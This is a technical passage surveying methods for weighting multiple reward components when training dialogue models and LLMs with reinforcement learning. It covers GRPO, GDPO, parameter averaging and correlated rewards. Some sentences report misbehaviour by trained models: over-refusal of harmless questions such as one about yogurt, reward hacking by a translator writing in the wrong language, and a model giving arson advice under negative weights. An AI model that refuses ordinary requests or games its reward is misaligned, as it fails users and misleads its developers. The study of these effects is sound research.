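*Reward-Balancing for Statistical Spoken Dialogue Systems using Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (Ultes, Budzianowski and colleagues, 2017) describes a systematic search for reward weights in systems that help people find a hotel, restaurant, television or laptop. The systems' policies only chose the next action, such as asking for more detail or making an offer, and were not language models. The reward had two components, task success and dialogue length. Putting too much weight on success does little to discourage irritating repetition, while putting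 too little on it leads the system to make offers before it has found out what the user wants.

The usual reward was 20 points for a successful dialogue minus 1 point per turn. Training a separate policy for each alternative weighting would have taken a lot of computation, so the team trained one policy per domain that took the weights as an input. Each policy was trained on 3,000 simulated dialogues, with new random weights for each dialogue. The team then tested nine weightings on 300 dialogues each and averaged the results over five training runs. The success rate rose with the weight on success, then levelled off. The team picked a weight by hand, slightly above the point where the success rate levelled off.

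Finally, they trained new policies with the chosen weights fixed, using 4,000 dialogues per domain. They kept the penalty at 1 point per turn and changed only the reward for success. There was no KL penalty, so only the ratio of the success reward to the turn penalty affected which policy was best.

| Domain | Success, usual reward | Success, chosen reward | Turns, usual | Turns, chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
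| Cambridge restaurants | 88.8% | 86.2% | 6.4 | 6.3 |
| Cambridge hotels | 75.1% | 79.8% | 8.1 | 8.2 |
| San Francisco restaurants | 62.4% | 65.7% | 8.5 | 9.1 |
| San Francisco hotels | 66.7% | 69.4% | 8.0 | 8.0 |
| Televisions | 75.7% | 80.5% | 7.4 | 7.4 |
| Laptops | 44.6% | 54.6% | 7.5 | 8.7 |

In five domains, the search led to a success reward of 30 or 47 points, and the success rate rose by between 2.7 and 10 percentage points. The best balance differed between domains. The gain required no extra turns for televisions and San Francisco hotels, but it added 1.2 turns per dialogue for laptops. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much a user minds a longer conversation, which the simulation could not measure.

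In the Cambridge restaurant domain, the search recommended only 14 points, and the success rate fell. When Ultes and colleagues later trained separate policies for each weighting, they got a different curve for this domain and concluded that the single policy's results had been misleading because it generalised poorly across weights. They suggested setting a minimum weight for success to prevent such mistakes. The single policy still needed only 3,000 training dialogues per domain, compared with 9,000 for the separate policies.

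### Setting the weights after training

A search like this becomes much harder with a large language model and more components. If the weights add up to 1 and move in steps of 0.1, two components have 11 possible weightings, three have 66 and five have 1,001. Different users may also want different weights. Some researchers have therefore looked for ways to choose the weights after training.

Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, trained one model for each reward, all from the same starting model, and then averaged the models' parameters:

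combined parameters = λ₁ × parameters of model 1 + … + λₙ × parameters of model n

The λs add up to 1 and set the trade-off between the rewards. A developer can try many settings without further training, and each setting gives a single model that takes no more compute to run than any of the originals. It isn't obvious that averaging parameters should work, since a network's output is not a simple function of them. The method relies on the models staying close enough to their shared starting point that the averaged network scores at least as well on each reward as the average of the originals' scores. Rame and colleagues proved that this approximately holds in a simplified case, but for real networks the evidence is empirical.

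They tested parameter averaging on LLaMA-7b, an early open model from Meta, with tasks that included summarising, answering technical questions and acting as a general assistant. In the two summarisation tasks, they compared averaging, which needed two training runs, with training a separate model on each of a range of weighted sums. They scored each method by the area between its trade-off curve and an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging came close to matching separate training, scoring 0.367 against 0.340 for news articles and 1.176 against 1.186 for Reddit posts.

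The evidence for dialogue is weaker. In the assistant task, the team compared the averaged models with separate training only at equal weights. The reward models also all judged whether an answer was adequate, and differed mainly in how their developers had built them. Components that really conflict, such as helpfulness and refusal, would have made a harder test.

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, showed that the averaged parameters need not include the best policy for a given weighting. They combined the models' output probabilities instead, a method that follows from the formula for the optimal policy. Suppose that model i is optimal for reward rᵢ alone, so that its probabilities are proportional to reference(y) × e^(rᵢ(y)/β). Raising each model's probabilities to the power wᵢ and multiplying them together gives:

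model₁(y)^w₁ × … × modelₙ(y)^wₙ ∝ reference(y) × e^((w₁r₁(y) + … + wₙrₙ(y))/β)

If the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is exactly the optimal policy for the weighted sum. In practice, the team applied the rule to one token at a time and always took the highest-scoring token, which is only an approximation for whole replies. All the models have to run at once, so the method needs more memory than averaging their parameters.

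On an assistant task with equal weights on rewards for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour, the method achieved 12.8% more total reward than parameter averaging. It did worse than training directly on the weighted sum when balancing harmlessness against humour. Shi and colleagues cautioned that, because of overoptimisation, higher reward alone does not prove the replies are better.

Their method also accepts negative weights. With a weight of 5 on the helpfulness model and −4 on the harmlessness model, the average harmlessness score fell from −8.26 to −14.88, and the combined model gave enthusiastic advice on arson. A company that lets users set the weights would therefore need to restrict the range of weights.

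A third approach is to train one model that receives the weights as an input, as Ultes and colleagues did. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues tried this with a language model navigating mazes described in text. The model began to ignore the weights, and its results were identical with fixed and random weights. *Swiss-Knife* (2026) proposed a system whose objectives developers can change while the model is in use, and which selects replies by comparing candidates instead of maximising a score.

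### The cost of deciding early

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) argues that training on one weighting makes a model less useful under others. When β is small, the optimal policy puts nearly all its probability on the best reply for the training weights. If another weighting has a different best reply, the model will rarely produce it. Gans proves that, for a sufficiently small β, the trained policy gets a lower average reward than a selector that first learns the user's weights and then picks the best reply the original model could give.

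Suppose the story chatbot is trained with weights of 0.7 for candour and 0.3 for warmth, and with β at 0.1. It then gives reply A 94% of the time. For a user whose own weights are 0.2 and 0.8, its replies are worth 0.22 on average, while the selector would choose B, which is worth 0.8. The untrained model would also serve this user better, with an average of 0.47. Raising β to 1 increases the trained model's value to this user from 0.22 to 0.43, but lowers its value under the training weights from 0.68 to 0.50. Gans therefore recommends a stronger KL penalty when a developer must train on one weighting but expects preferences to vary.

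However, the proof assumes an ideal selector that always finds the best reply and needs no resources to search for it. If the original model writes the desired reply once in a thousand attempts, a real selector would need about a thousand samples on average, and a scorer accurate enough to recognise it. Gans accepts that training is better when such a search would be too slow or expensive, and proves that training helps when the objective is stable and the reward measures it correctly. The theorem shows that a loss exists but doesn't establish how large it would be for a real chatbot.

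Experiments by Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues suggest how training on fixed weights can limit a model, though they did not involve dialogue. In the maze task, the reward was the average of four components: reaching the exit, collecting gold, collecting diamonds and avoiding lava. Training with GRPO on this reward nearly eliminated the differences between a model's attempts at the same maze. Under the same reward, the best of three attempts per maze scored 0.432 on average for the trained model and 0.341 for the untrained one. With thirty attempts, the trained model still scored 0.432, while the untrained model reached 0.714.

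In the other three tasks in that comparison (reading, reasoning and tool use), the untrained model didn't match the trained one even with thirty attempts. On the reading questions, its best attempt averaged 0.423, against 0.728 for the trained model. Keeping a model's answers varied and selecting the best one later works only if the model can already produce good answers.

The harm from fixing the weights early also depends on how much the components disagree. Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues ran their method on UltraFeedback, a collection of general instructions, with five scores from one reward model. The scores were so closely correlated that they acted almost as a single score, and training for a variety of trade-offs gave no better results than ordinary training. When components agree that closely, most weightings favour the same replies, so fixing the weights early does little harm.

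## Why does a component's influence differ from its stated weight?

A weight multiplies a component's score, but the policy changes in response to the advantage, which depends on how replies compare with each other. A component's *effective weight*, its actual influence on the policy update, can therefore be very different from its stated weight. One cause is correlation, since the combined score counts a quality twice if two components measure it. But effective weights can differ from stated weights even when the components are independent.

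### Scores that vary more count for more

Suppose a chatbot's reward is the sum of a helpfulness score from a reward model and a politeness score from a classifier, both with a weight of 1. Among the replies to one prompt, the standard deviation is 3 for helpfulness and 0.1 for politeness. If the scores are independent, the variance of the total reward is 3² + 0.1² = 9.01, and helpfulness contributes 9 of that, or 99.9%. A reply that is two standard deviations more polite than average gains 0.2 points, the same as a reply that is one fifteenth of a standard deviation more helpful than average.

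In general, component i supplies this share of the variance of the combined reward:

share of component i = wᵢ²σᵢ² / (w₁²σ₁² + … + wₙ²σₙ²)

Here σᵢ is the component's standard deviation among replies to the same prompt. Politeness would need a weight of 30 to contribute half the variance. Only the spread within a group of replies matters, so a safety model that scores every reply 0.99 has no influence on the advantages, whatever its weight.

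Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025) proved a related result for GRPO with very large groups in *MO-GRPO*. If the components are uncorrelated, each component's correlation with the advantage equals its standard deviation divided by the standard deviation of the total. In the example, the correlations are 0.999 for helpfulness and 0.033 for politeness.

They also showed the effect in practice by training small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of an accuracy score and a readability score, and the readability score varied more. With Llama 3.2 3B, GRPO raised readability from 0.67 to 0.90 but lowered accuracy from 0.65 to 0.60. In one case the model wrote English instead of Japanese and received a readability score of 0.99. A judge model preferred the trained model's translations to the original model's only 35.6% of the time. When they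 divided each score by its own standard deviation within the group, accuracy rose from 0.65 to 0.66 and readability from 0.67 to 0.69, and the judge preferred the trained model's translations 68.8% of the time.

The readability score was also faulty because it rewarded text in the wrong language. In a similar test with Chinese, 68.7% of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 14.7% before training. Adding a large penalty for output in the wrong language cut this to 1.2%, and the GRPO model then won 71.5% of comparisons with the original, close to the 74.0% with separate normalisation. The damage came from a faulty component combined with a large effective weight, and fixing either removed most of it.

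When scores are combined, including learned dialogue rewards, those that vary over a wider range have more influence at the same weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, scores spread out when raters agree strongly, so a component can gain influence merely because its comparisons were easy to judge.

Experiments on effective weights have mostly used tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics, code and tool use, rather than open dialogue. In the test closest to dialogue, Ichihara and colleagues trained models on general instructions, combining a learned reward model with a score for staying close to a reference length. With Qwen2.5 3B, GRPO raised the reward model's score from 5.55 to 5.81 but lowered the length score from 0.42 to 0.36. Normalising each reward separately left both scores almost unchanged, at 5.51 and 0.44. The team considered this the right outcome for conflicting goals,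 but they didn't evaluate the replies with a separate score, so it isn't clear that either method improved them.

### Normalising each component separately

Sparrow's developers had already divided each of their two main scores by a running standard deviation. In the NVIDIA paper *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) instead normalise every component within each group of replies, as Ichihara's team did. They argue that GRPO also has a problem unrelated to scale.

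GRPO adds the components and then normalises the total. GDPO normalises each component k first, and then adds the results with their weights:

Aₖ = (rₖ − mean of rₖ in the group) / standard deviation of rₖ in the group

A = w₁A₁ + … + wₙAₙ

Finally, GDPO subtracts the mean of A over the whole training batch and divides by its standard deviation, so that adding more components doesn't make the updates larger. Developers have to apply the weights after the first normalisation, because the division in that step cancels any weight applied earlier.

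Suppose there are two pass-or-fail components and two replies per prompt. In one group, the first reply fails both checks and the second passes one, so the totals are 0 and 1. In another, the first fails both and the second passes both, so the totals are 0 and 2. GRPO gives advantages of −0.7071 and 0.7071 in both groups, because dividing by the sample standard deviation removes the difference in size. GDPO normalizes each component separately and then adds the results, which gives ±0.7071 in the first group and ±1.4142 in the second. It therefore reinforces a reply that passes both checks more strongly than a reply that passes only one.

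Separate normalisation also gives more credit for passing a check that few replies pass. Suppose that of four replies to a factual question, one is accurate but too long, two are short but inaccurate, and one is inaccurate and too long. The first three each have a total reward of 1, so GRPO gives each an advantage of 0.5. GDPO gives 0.63 to the accurate reply and 0.37 to each short one, before its final rescaling.

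GDPO still provides no training signal when two equally weighted components add up to the same total for every reply in a group. Liu and colleagues give the example of three replies that score 1, 1 and 0 on one component and 0, 0 and 1 on the other. The two components' advantages are non-zero but exactly opposite, so they cancel when added.

The paper compared the two methods on tool use, mathematics and code. The AIME problems come from an American mathematics competition. The length limit for answers was 4,000 tokens.

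| Task and model | Measure | Before training | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 17.9% | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 4.7% | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 1.5B | Accuracy | 29.8% | 23.1% | 29.4% |
| | Over the length limit | 91.5% | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| AIME, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 55.4% | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 85.6% | 2.1% | 0.2% |
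| Codeforces, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Tests passed | 46.5% | 68.1% | 71.2% |
| | Over the length limit | 82.8% | 18.1% | 18.4% |

GDPO was usually better. On AIME, it mainly reduced the accuracy lost by training for short answers, though GRPO was slightly more accurate on some of the other mathematics benchmarks. With a third component for code that runs without errors, GDPO and GRPO passed about the same share of Codeforces tests (69.4% and 69.5%), but GDPO's programs had fewer bugs.

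A simpler change is to stop dividing by the standard deviation in GRPO. The two groups in the first example would then get different advantages, ±0.5 and ±1. In the tool-use task, the model trained this way reached 29.3% accuracy but used the correct format 0% of the time. Liu and colleagues attribute the failure to unstable training. The difference in scale may also have contributed, since the correctness reward ranged from −3 to 3 and the format reward only from 0 to 1. GDPO both corrects for scale and keeps more distinctions between replies, so we can't tell from the tool-use results how much each effect matters. Scale probably matters more for learned dialogue rewards, because continuous scores rarely give two replies exactly the same total.

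Even after normalisation, a component's effective weight can differ from its stated weight. *Make Sparse Rewards Count* (2026) shows that, under idealised GDPO, a component's share of the squared advantages in a batch is proportional to the fraction of groups in which it varies. If helpfulness varies in 90% of groups and safety in 10%, helpfulness contributes nine times as much. The paper derives weights that compensate for this.

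Dividing by a standard deviation can also exaggerate small or rare differences. If 15 of 16 replies pass a check, the one that fails gets a normalised score of −3.75, and the others get 0.25 each. *Multi-Objective and Mixed-Reward Reinforcement Learning via Reward-Decorrelated Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that ties, outliers and skewed scores can concentrate most of a component's normalised advantage on a single reply. In dialogue, a false alarm from a safety classifier could have this effect. The paper proposes replacing the scores with values based mainly on their rank, within fixed limits. If every reply is polite and the scores run from 0.981 to 0.984, normalisation magnifies a difference that is probably noise.

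Ichihara and colleagues warn that giving components equal influence can be a poor choice when one goal matters more or one reward model is less reliable. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, records four attempts to use GDPO variants, none of which beat a single reward in which the secondary components counted only after correctness. The guide's explanation is that normalising the components separately diluted the correctness signal. However, one run was unstable and another ran out of memory, so the results are weak evidence against GDPO itself.

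### Easy components can dominate

In the mathematics experiments, the length and correctness components both scored 0 or 1 and had equal weights. Yet under both GRPO and GDPO, the length score reached its maximum within about 100 training steps, while correctness at first fell. A model can learn to write less on every problem, but getting more answers right takes different improvements on different problems.

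Liu and colleagues tried to correct this by lowering the weight on length while keeping the weight on correctness at 1. With the 7B model, reducing the length weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 barely changed how often AIME answers broke the limit. The rate moved by at most 0.4 percentage points under GRPO and 1.3 under GDPO, and it didn't always rise as the weight fell. Only a weight of 0.25 clearly relaxed the limit, so the pressure towards short answers did not fall in proportion to the weight.

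Their more effective fix was a *conditional reward*, which pays for an easy component only when a harder one reaches a threshold:

conditional length reward = 1 if the answer is short enough and correct, otherwise 0

With equal weights, the plain sum gives 1 point to both a short wrong answer and a long correct one. The conditional reward gives 0 points to any wrong answer, 1 to a long correct answer and 2 to a short correct one.

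Under GDPO, this change raised the 7B model's AIME accuracy from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the 55.4% it had before training. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%. Under GRPO, accuracy rose from 50.2% to 53.3%, but 29.2% of answers were over the limit. The effect of the weights also became more predictable, since lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.25 now steadily increased the number of long answers.

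A chatbot developer could use the same rule to reward politeness or brevity only in replies that are helpful enough. But the model would then learn no politeness from prompts where all its replies fall below the helpfulness threshold. The threshold would also apply to a learned score, which is less reliable than an exact check of a mathematical answer.

Safety is a harder case because it may be both the more important component and the easier one to learn, since refusing is easy. Rewarding safety only in helpful replies would deny credit to correct refusals. Rewarding helpfulness only in safe replies rightly puts safety first, but the policy can still earn the safety reward by refusing everything.

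### When more weight on syntax made syntax worse

Difficulty can make a weight ineffective, but in one study increasing a weight had the opposite of its intended effect. Rombach, Lauer and Mehdiyev (2026), in *Improving LLM-Generated Process Model Quality Through Reinforcement Learning*, trained language models to turn written descriptions of business processes into diagrams. Automated checks scored each diagram from 0 to 1 for syntax (whether it follows the rules of the notation), readability and similarity to a reference diagram. They used a method related to GRPO that normalises the combined reward within groups of four.

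The experiment compared equal weights with three settings that gave one component 60% and the other two 20% each. All the models had first been trained on example diagrams, and the scores are averages over the valid diagrams among 105 attempts.

| Model and emphasis | Syntax | Readability | Similarity | Valid diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, equal weights | 0.926 | 0.934 | 0.594 | 102 |
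| Llama 3.1 8B, syntax | 0.662 | 0.884 | 0.551 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, readability | 0.871 | 0.813 | 0.593 | 82 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, similarity | 0.801 | 0.822 | 0.564 | 38 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, equal weights | 0.888 | 0.923 | 0.567 | 101 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, syntax | 0.881 | 0.930 | 0.585 | 99 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, readability | 0.812 | 0.946 | 0.592 | 102 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B, similarity | 0.816 | 0.962 | 0.548 | 92 |

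For Llama, each component scored lower when it had 60% of the weight than when all the weights were equal. Applying the syntax-weighted reward's weights of 60%, 20% and 20% to the scores in the table gives 0.68 for the model trained on that reward and 0.86 for the model trained with equal weights. So training on the syntax-weighted reward failed to find the better diagrams, even though that reward gives them a higher score.

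Rombach and colleagues offer two explanations. If the four sampled diagrams have similar syntax, a reward dominated by syntax gives the algorithm little information for ranking them, and the policy drifts. The three scores also share one diagram, so changing it to improve one score can damage the structure that all three depend on. Both are plausible, but the researchers didn't report how much syntax varied within each group of four, which would have tested the first.

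The account holds only partly for Qwen. Giving syntax 60% of the weight made no significant difference to Qwen's syntax score. Putting more weight on readability improved readability but lowered the syntax score, and putting more weight on similarity reduced similarity.

The results also depended on the starting model. When Llama had not first learned from example diagrams, the order reversed. The syntax-weighted reward led to a syntax score of 0.769 and equal weights to 0.664, although only 26 of the diagrams produced with the syntax-weighted reward were valid. The equal-weight score was close to the poor score that the syntax-weighted reward produced in the main experiment. The researchers also programmed the equal-weight reward in two mathematically identical ways, and the resulting Llama models scored 0.869 and 0.926 for syntax, so chance or small software details may account for a difference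 of almost 0.06.

The fall to 0.662 is much larger than that, but the study tested only one unequal ratio and reports no repeated training runs. Its recommendation to start with equal weights is reasonable for similar diagram tasks. For chatbots, the study's main lesson is that developers should check whether raising a weight improved the corresponding score.

### Discounting components that are nearly perfect

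A component can also keep too much influence after the model has largely mastered it. Under GDPO, a format check that 95% of replies pass still produces full-sized advantages in every group where one reply fails. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered*, reduce each weight as the component approaches its maximum:

adjusted weight of component k = wₖ(1 − sₖ)^γ

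Here sₖ is the component's average score in the current batch, as a fraction of its possible range, and γ controls the strength of the discount. When γ = 0, the method is the same as GDPO. Suppose format averages 0.95 and correctness 0.40, with equal stated weights. At γ = 1, the adjusted weights are 0.05 for format and 0.60 for correctness, so correctness counts twelve times as much as format.

This can change whether training makes a reply more or less likely. Suppose a reply has a normalised score of 1.5 for format and −0.5 for correctness. Its advantage is positive under GDPO but becomes negative once γ exceeds ln 3 / ln 12, or about 0.44.

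Tests of the method covered mathematics and code, and the mathematics tasks used reward components for correctness, length and format. The method was more accurate than GDPO in 12 of 15 mathematics comparisons, with the largest gain on AIME, from 11.5% to 16.5%. In 10 of the 15, more of its answers exceeded the length limit than GDPO's did, but the share was never above 1.7%. In a separate test with a reasoning model, average accuracy rose from 22.8% to 26.6%, while the average answer grew from 333 to 459 tokens. These results come from single training runs.

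A comparison with repeated runs included other methods that adjust weights during training. The saturation method averaged 49.9% with γ at 0.75, SAW averaged 47.4%, and GDPO averaged 42.6%. SAW gives more weight to components whose scores vary more relative to their average. The difference between SAW and the saturation method is uncertain because both methods' results varied by around two percentage points between runs. Their answers were equally long. The untrained model scored 47.8% but used 2,212 tokens per answer instead of about 855.

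The discount also depends on accurate scores. To test this, Wang, Chen and colleagues set the length reward to zero for about 30% of replies, regardless of their length. Correctness fell by 5.9 percentage points with GDPO and by 2.1 to 2.7 with the saturation method, again in single runs. The smaller drop is encouraging for noisy rewards, though errors in a learned reward model are unlikely to be this random.

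To use the method on dialogue, a developer would first need to know the range of every score. Bradley–Terry scores have no maximum, so the developer would have to convert them, for instance into the probability of beating a benchmark reply. Even then, the maximum may be unreachable. If the best possible replies average only 0.8, the method will always treat the remaining 0.2 as room for improvement.

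A bigger concern is that some components' scores need to stay near their maximum. A safety score averaging 0.98 would keep only about a twentieth of its weight at γ = 0.75. The weight would recover if the average fell, but the model could become less safe in the meantime. Wang, Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't guarantee that a model will keep scoring well on a component it has mastered.

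### Giving each reward to the tokens it concerns

The methods above all give every token in a reply the same advantage. If a reply contains a correct tool call but lacks a required tag, the penalty for the missing tag also applies to the tokens of the correct call. *Each Reward to Its Relevant Tokens* (Zhai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) keeps GDPO's separate advantages but distributes each one unevenly across the reply's tokens.

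Their method uses the information behind each check, such as the required format, a database error or the correct answer. After the policy has written a reply, the method runs the policy over the same text twice, once with the information for all the checks in the prompt and once with the information for one check removed. At each token, it measures how much the policy's prediction of the next token changes. A large change suggests that the token matters to that check. The component's advantage at token t is then multiplied by:

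token weight = (1 − β) + β × (change at token t / average change in the reply)

The main experiments use β = 0.5 (β is not the KL penalty strength here). A token with three times the average change gets a weight of 2, and one with no change gets 0.5. The weights average 1 over the reply, so the component's total credit stays the same.

In the tool-use task, 97% of replies had the correct format after ten training steps, compared with 2% for GDPO, but the two methods' final results were close. When the models wrote database queries, average accuracy rose from 67.3% to 68.6% for a 3B model and from 71.6% to 73.2% for a 7B model. Randomly shuffling the token weights within each reply reduced the 7B result to 71.0%, slightly below GDPO, so the gain depended on giving credit to the right tokens. Each training step took 10% to 20% longer.

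The task most like dialogue was following instructions with five to thirteen checkable constraints, such as ending with a given phrase. On IFBench, a benchmark whose constraints did not appear in training, the share of replies that met every constraint rose from 36.4% to 38.8% for one model and from 35.7% to 38.9% for another. The second model's score on another benchmark fell from 55.3% to 53.5%.

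Zhai and colleagues note that their method needs a text description of what each check looks for, and that they didn't test rewards from judge models. A chatbot rule against giving financial advice would be easy to put into the prompt, and a violation might affect only one sentence. A reward model trained on general preferences outputs only a number, so it has no such text to add or remove. Qualities such as warmth may also depend on the whole reply, so spreading the credit evenly could work better for them.

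## How do the weights and the correlations among components affect each other?

Normalising each component separately puts the components on a similar scale, but they may still be correlated. If the safest replies to a prompt tend to be the least helpful, rewarding safety lowers helpfulness, and a small positive weight on helpfulness may not prevent that. Training also changes the replies the policy writes, which can change the correlation.

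### Within prompts, across prompts and across checkpoints

Suppose a chatbot receives one question about boiling an egg and another about sleeping pills. It can answer each fully or cautiously.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Egg, full | 8 | 8 |
| Egg, cautious | 6 | 9 |
| Pills, full | 4 | 1 |
| Pills, cautious | 2 | 3 |

Within each prompt, the more helpful reply is less safe, so helpfulness and safety are negatively correlated. Across prompts, they are positively correlated because replies about eggs score higher on both. Pooling all four replies gives a correlation of 0.77, which hides the conflict within each prompt.

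The correlation between helpfulness and safety across checkpoints (versions of the policy saved during training) depends on what the policy learns. If the policy shifts from an even mix of both kinds of reply to only cautious ones, average helpfulness falls from 5 to 4 and average safety rises from 5.25 to 6, so the correlation is negative. If the policy learns to write better replies of both kinds, both averages rise and the correlation is positive.

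GRPO and GDPO compare replies to the same prompt, so only the within-prompt correlation affects their updates. Methods that normalise over a whole batch are also affected by differences between prompts. The correlation across checkpoints describes the path of a training run, and matters when researchers look for the component scores at which the evaluation score peaks.

Published correlations often pool replies to many prompts. *Poolwise* (2026) finds that in *HelpSteer2* (2024), a set of human ratings of chatbot replies, differences between prompts account for about 64% of the variation in how complex a reply is, but only 7% of the variation in how correct it is. A pooled correlation with complexity may therefore largely reflect which questions call for complex answers.

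### Why a component can fall despite a positive weight

Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy multiplies the reference model's probability of each reply by e^(R/β), where R is the weighted sum, and then rescales. When the scores follow a normal distribution, this has a simple effect. Take a single score x with mean 0 and variance 1, and multiply its density by e^(tx):

e^(−x²/2) × e^(tx) = e^(−(x − t)²/2) × e^(t²/2)

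The last factor is a constant that rescaling removes. What remains is the same bell curve, centred on t instead of 0.

The same calculation works for several scores. Let r be the list of component scores for a reply to one prompt, m their averages under the reference model, w the weights, and Σ the covariance matrix, which holds each component's variance and each pair's covariance. Multiplying the joint density by e^(wᵀr/β) and completing the square in the exponent gives:

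−½(r − m)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − m) + wᵀr/β = −½(r − m − Σw/β)ᵀΣ⁻¹(r − m − Σw/β) + constant

The averages therefore move by Σw/β, and the covariances stay the same. For two components with variance 1 and correlation ρ:

change in component 1 = (w₁ + ρw₂)/β

change in component 2 = (ρw₁ + w₂)/β

With a correlation of −0.6 and weights of 1 and 0.5, the two components change by 0.7/β and −0.1/β. The second component falls even though its weight is positive, because the first component's weight lowers it by 0.6/β while its own weight raises it by only 0.5/β. It would need a weight above 0.6 to rise. A developer who wants the first component to gain twice as much as the second needs almost equal weights, in the ratio 1.3 to 1.1.

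The correlation ρ also determines how much changing the weights affects the result. Moving a weight of 1 from one component to the other changes each component's average by (1 − ρ)/β. This change is 1.6/β at a correlation of −0.6 but only 0.1/β at 0.9, where the developer's choice of weights hardly matters.

The normal model assumes there is always a better reply to find, and it is more reliable for small changes. With β at 0.1, it predicts that the first component in the example will rise by seven standard deviations, far beyond what samples from the reference model could confirm.

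Lu and Jiang (2026), in *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, proved a version for small steps that doesn't need normal scores:

change in component i ≈ step size × average within-prompt covariance of rᵢ with R

The theory was tested on small models with several tasks. On IFEval, which checks whether replies follow explicit instructions, the reward combined instruction following, helpfulness and conciseness. Helpfulness had a negative covariance with the combined reward on about 42% of prompts. It ended 0.04 below its starting value, while instruction following gained 0.19. This fits the theory only loosely, since helpfulness had a slightly positive covariance on average and its fall was close in size to the variation between runs.

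In other cases the covariance did not predict the decline. On a news summarisation task, the summaries' coverage of the article fell from 0.241 to 0.054, although its covariance with the combined reward was negative on only 1.9% of prompts. Lu and Jiang explain that the law describes only one step at a time. That seems incomplete, because a series of steps that each raise a score should also raise it overall. Another likely reason is that updating the network for one prompt also changes its replies to others, an effect the idealised step leaves out.

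Even so, their mathematics experiment shows that the other components caused much of the loss in accuracy. A model trained on accuracy alone finished at 0.535. When the reward also included clarity and conciseness, accuracy peaked at about 0.50 and finished at 0.358. Lu and Jiang then tried raising a component's weight whenever its covariance with the update fell below a target. The highest target raised final accuracy to 0.435 but lowered conciseness from 0.959 to 0.859, and accuracy ended up with 74% of the total weight. The method did not prevent the collapse in summary coverage.

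### Correlations measured in dialogue

In *Which Preferences to Train On?*, Lee, Cho and Park (2026) measured correlations between dialogue reward models on replies from a model trained on neither reward. They used prompts from HH-RLHF (helpful and harmless conversations collected by Bai and colleagues) and BeaverTails (a dataset of harmful requests). The table compares their results with human ratings from HelpSteer2 and two older datasets, Open Assistant and HelpSteer, which Wang, Dong and colleagues (2023) analysed in *HelpSteer*.

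| Pair | Source of scores | Dataset | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness and helpfulness | Reward models | HH-RLHF | −0.65 |
| | Reward models | BeaverTails | −0.66 |
| Humour and helpfulness | Reward models | HH-RLHF | −0.35 |
| | Reward models | BeaverTails | −0.43 |
| Humour and overall quality | People | Open Assistant | −0.10 |
| Correctness and helpfulness | People | HelpSteer | 0.85 |
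| | People | HelpSteer2 | 0.94 |
| Coherence and helpfulness | People | HelpSteer | 0.63 |
| | People | HelpSteer2 | 0.50 |
| Verbosity and helpfulness | People | HelpSteer | 0.26 |
| | People | HelpSteer2 | 0.06 |

The reward-model figures are rank correlations and the human ones are ordinary correlations, but that difference is much too small to explain the contrast. The helpfulness and harmlessness reward models conflict, putting two replies in the same order only 26% of the time. In the normal model, if both scores have the same variance, a correlation of about −0.65 means that the weight on helpfulness must be at least roughly two thirds of the weight on harmlessness to keep the helpfulness score from falling. This estimate is rough because all the figures in the table pool replies to different prompts.

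Some of the conflict may come from faulty scoring. When Lee and colleagues put most of the weight on harmlessness in HH-RLHF, their models refused to answer questions such as one about the health benefits of yogurt. The reward model used in training rewarded these refusals, while another kept for evaluation penalised them. But the correlation is just as negative on BeaverTails, where refusing is usually right, so faulty scoring is unlikely to explain all of the conflict.

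The human ratings also show that correlations depend on which model wrote the replies. Stronger models wrote the replies in HelpSteer2, and most of those replies were coherent. Because coherence varied less, it predicted helpfulness less well, while correctness predicted it better. A correlation measured before reinforcement learning may therefore be wrong for the trained policy.

Lee and colleagues found weaker correlations in summarisation, at about −0.19. For one pair of summary rewards, their method produced almost identical summaries at every weighting, and training a separate model for each weighting gave only slightly more variety. They attribute this to the lack of conflict between the rewards. Under the normal model, however, the weights should still have about 70% as much effect at −0.19 as at −0.65, which doesn't fully support that explanation. Perhaps some summaries were already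 close to the best available on both scores, which the normal model doesn't account for.

### How training changes a correlation

In the normal model, changing the weights changes the averages but not the correlation. With pass-or-fail scores, it can change the correlation too. Suppose a reply can pass or fail each of two checks, and w/β is 2 for any check that the reward includes. The optimal policy multiplies a reply's probability by e², or about 7.4, for each rewarded check it passes, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1.

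| | Reference model | Both checks rewarded | Only check 1 rewarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes both | 40% | 92.1% | 70.5% |
| Passes only check 1 | 10% | 3.1% | 17.6% |
| Passes only check 2 | 10% | 3.1% | 2.4% |
| Fails both | 40% | 1.7% | 9.5% |
| Correlation | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.44 |

Rewarding both checks cuts their correlation from 0.60 to 0.32, because nearly every reply now passes both and the few failures overlap less. The odds ratio, which is the product of the "both" and "neither" probabilities divided by the product of the other two, is 16 in all three columns because the factors of e² cancel. By this measure, the connection between the checks hasn't weakened. The last column also shows that a positive correlation can improve a component with zero weight, as the pass rate for check 2 rises from 50% to 73%.

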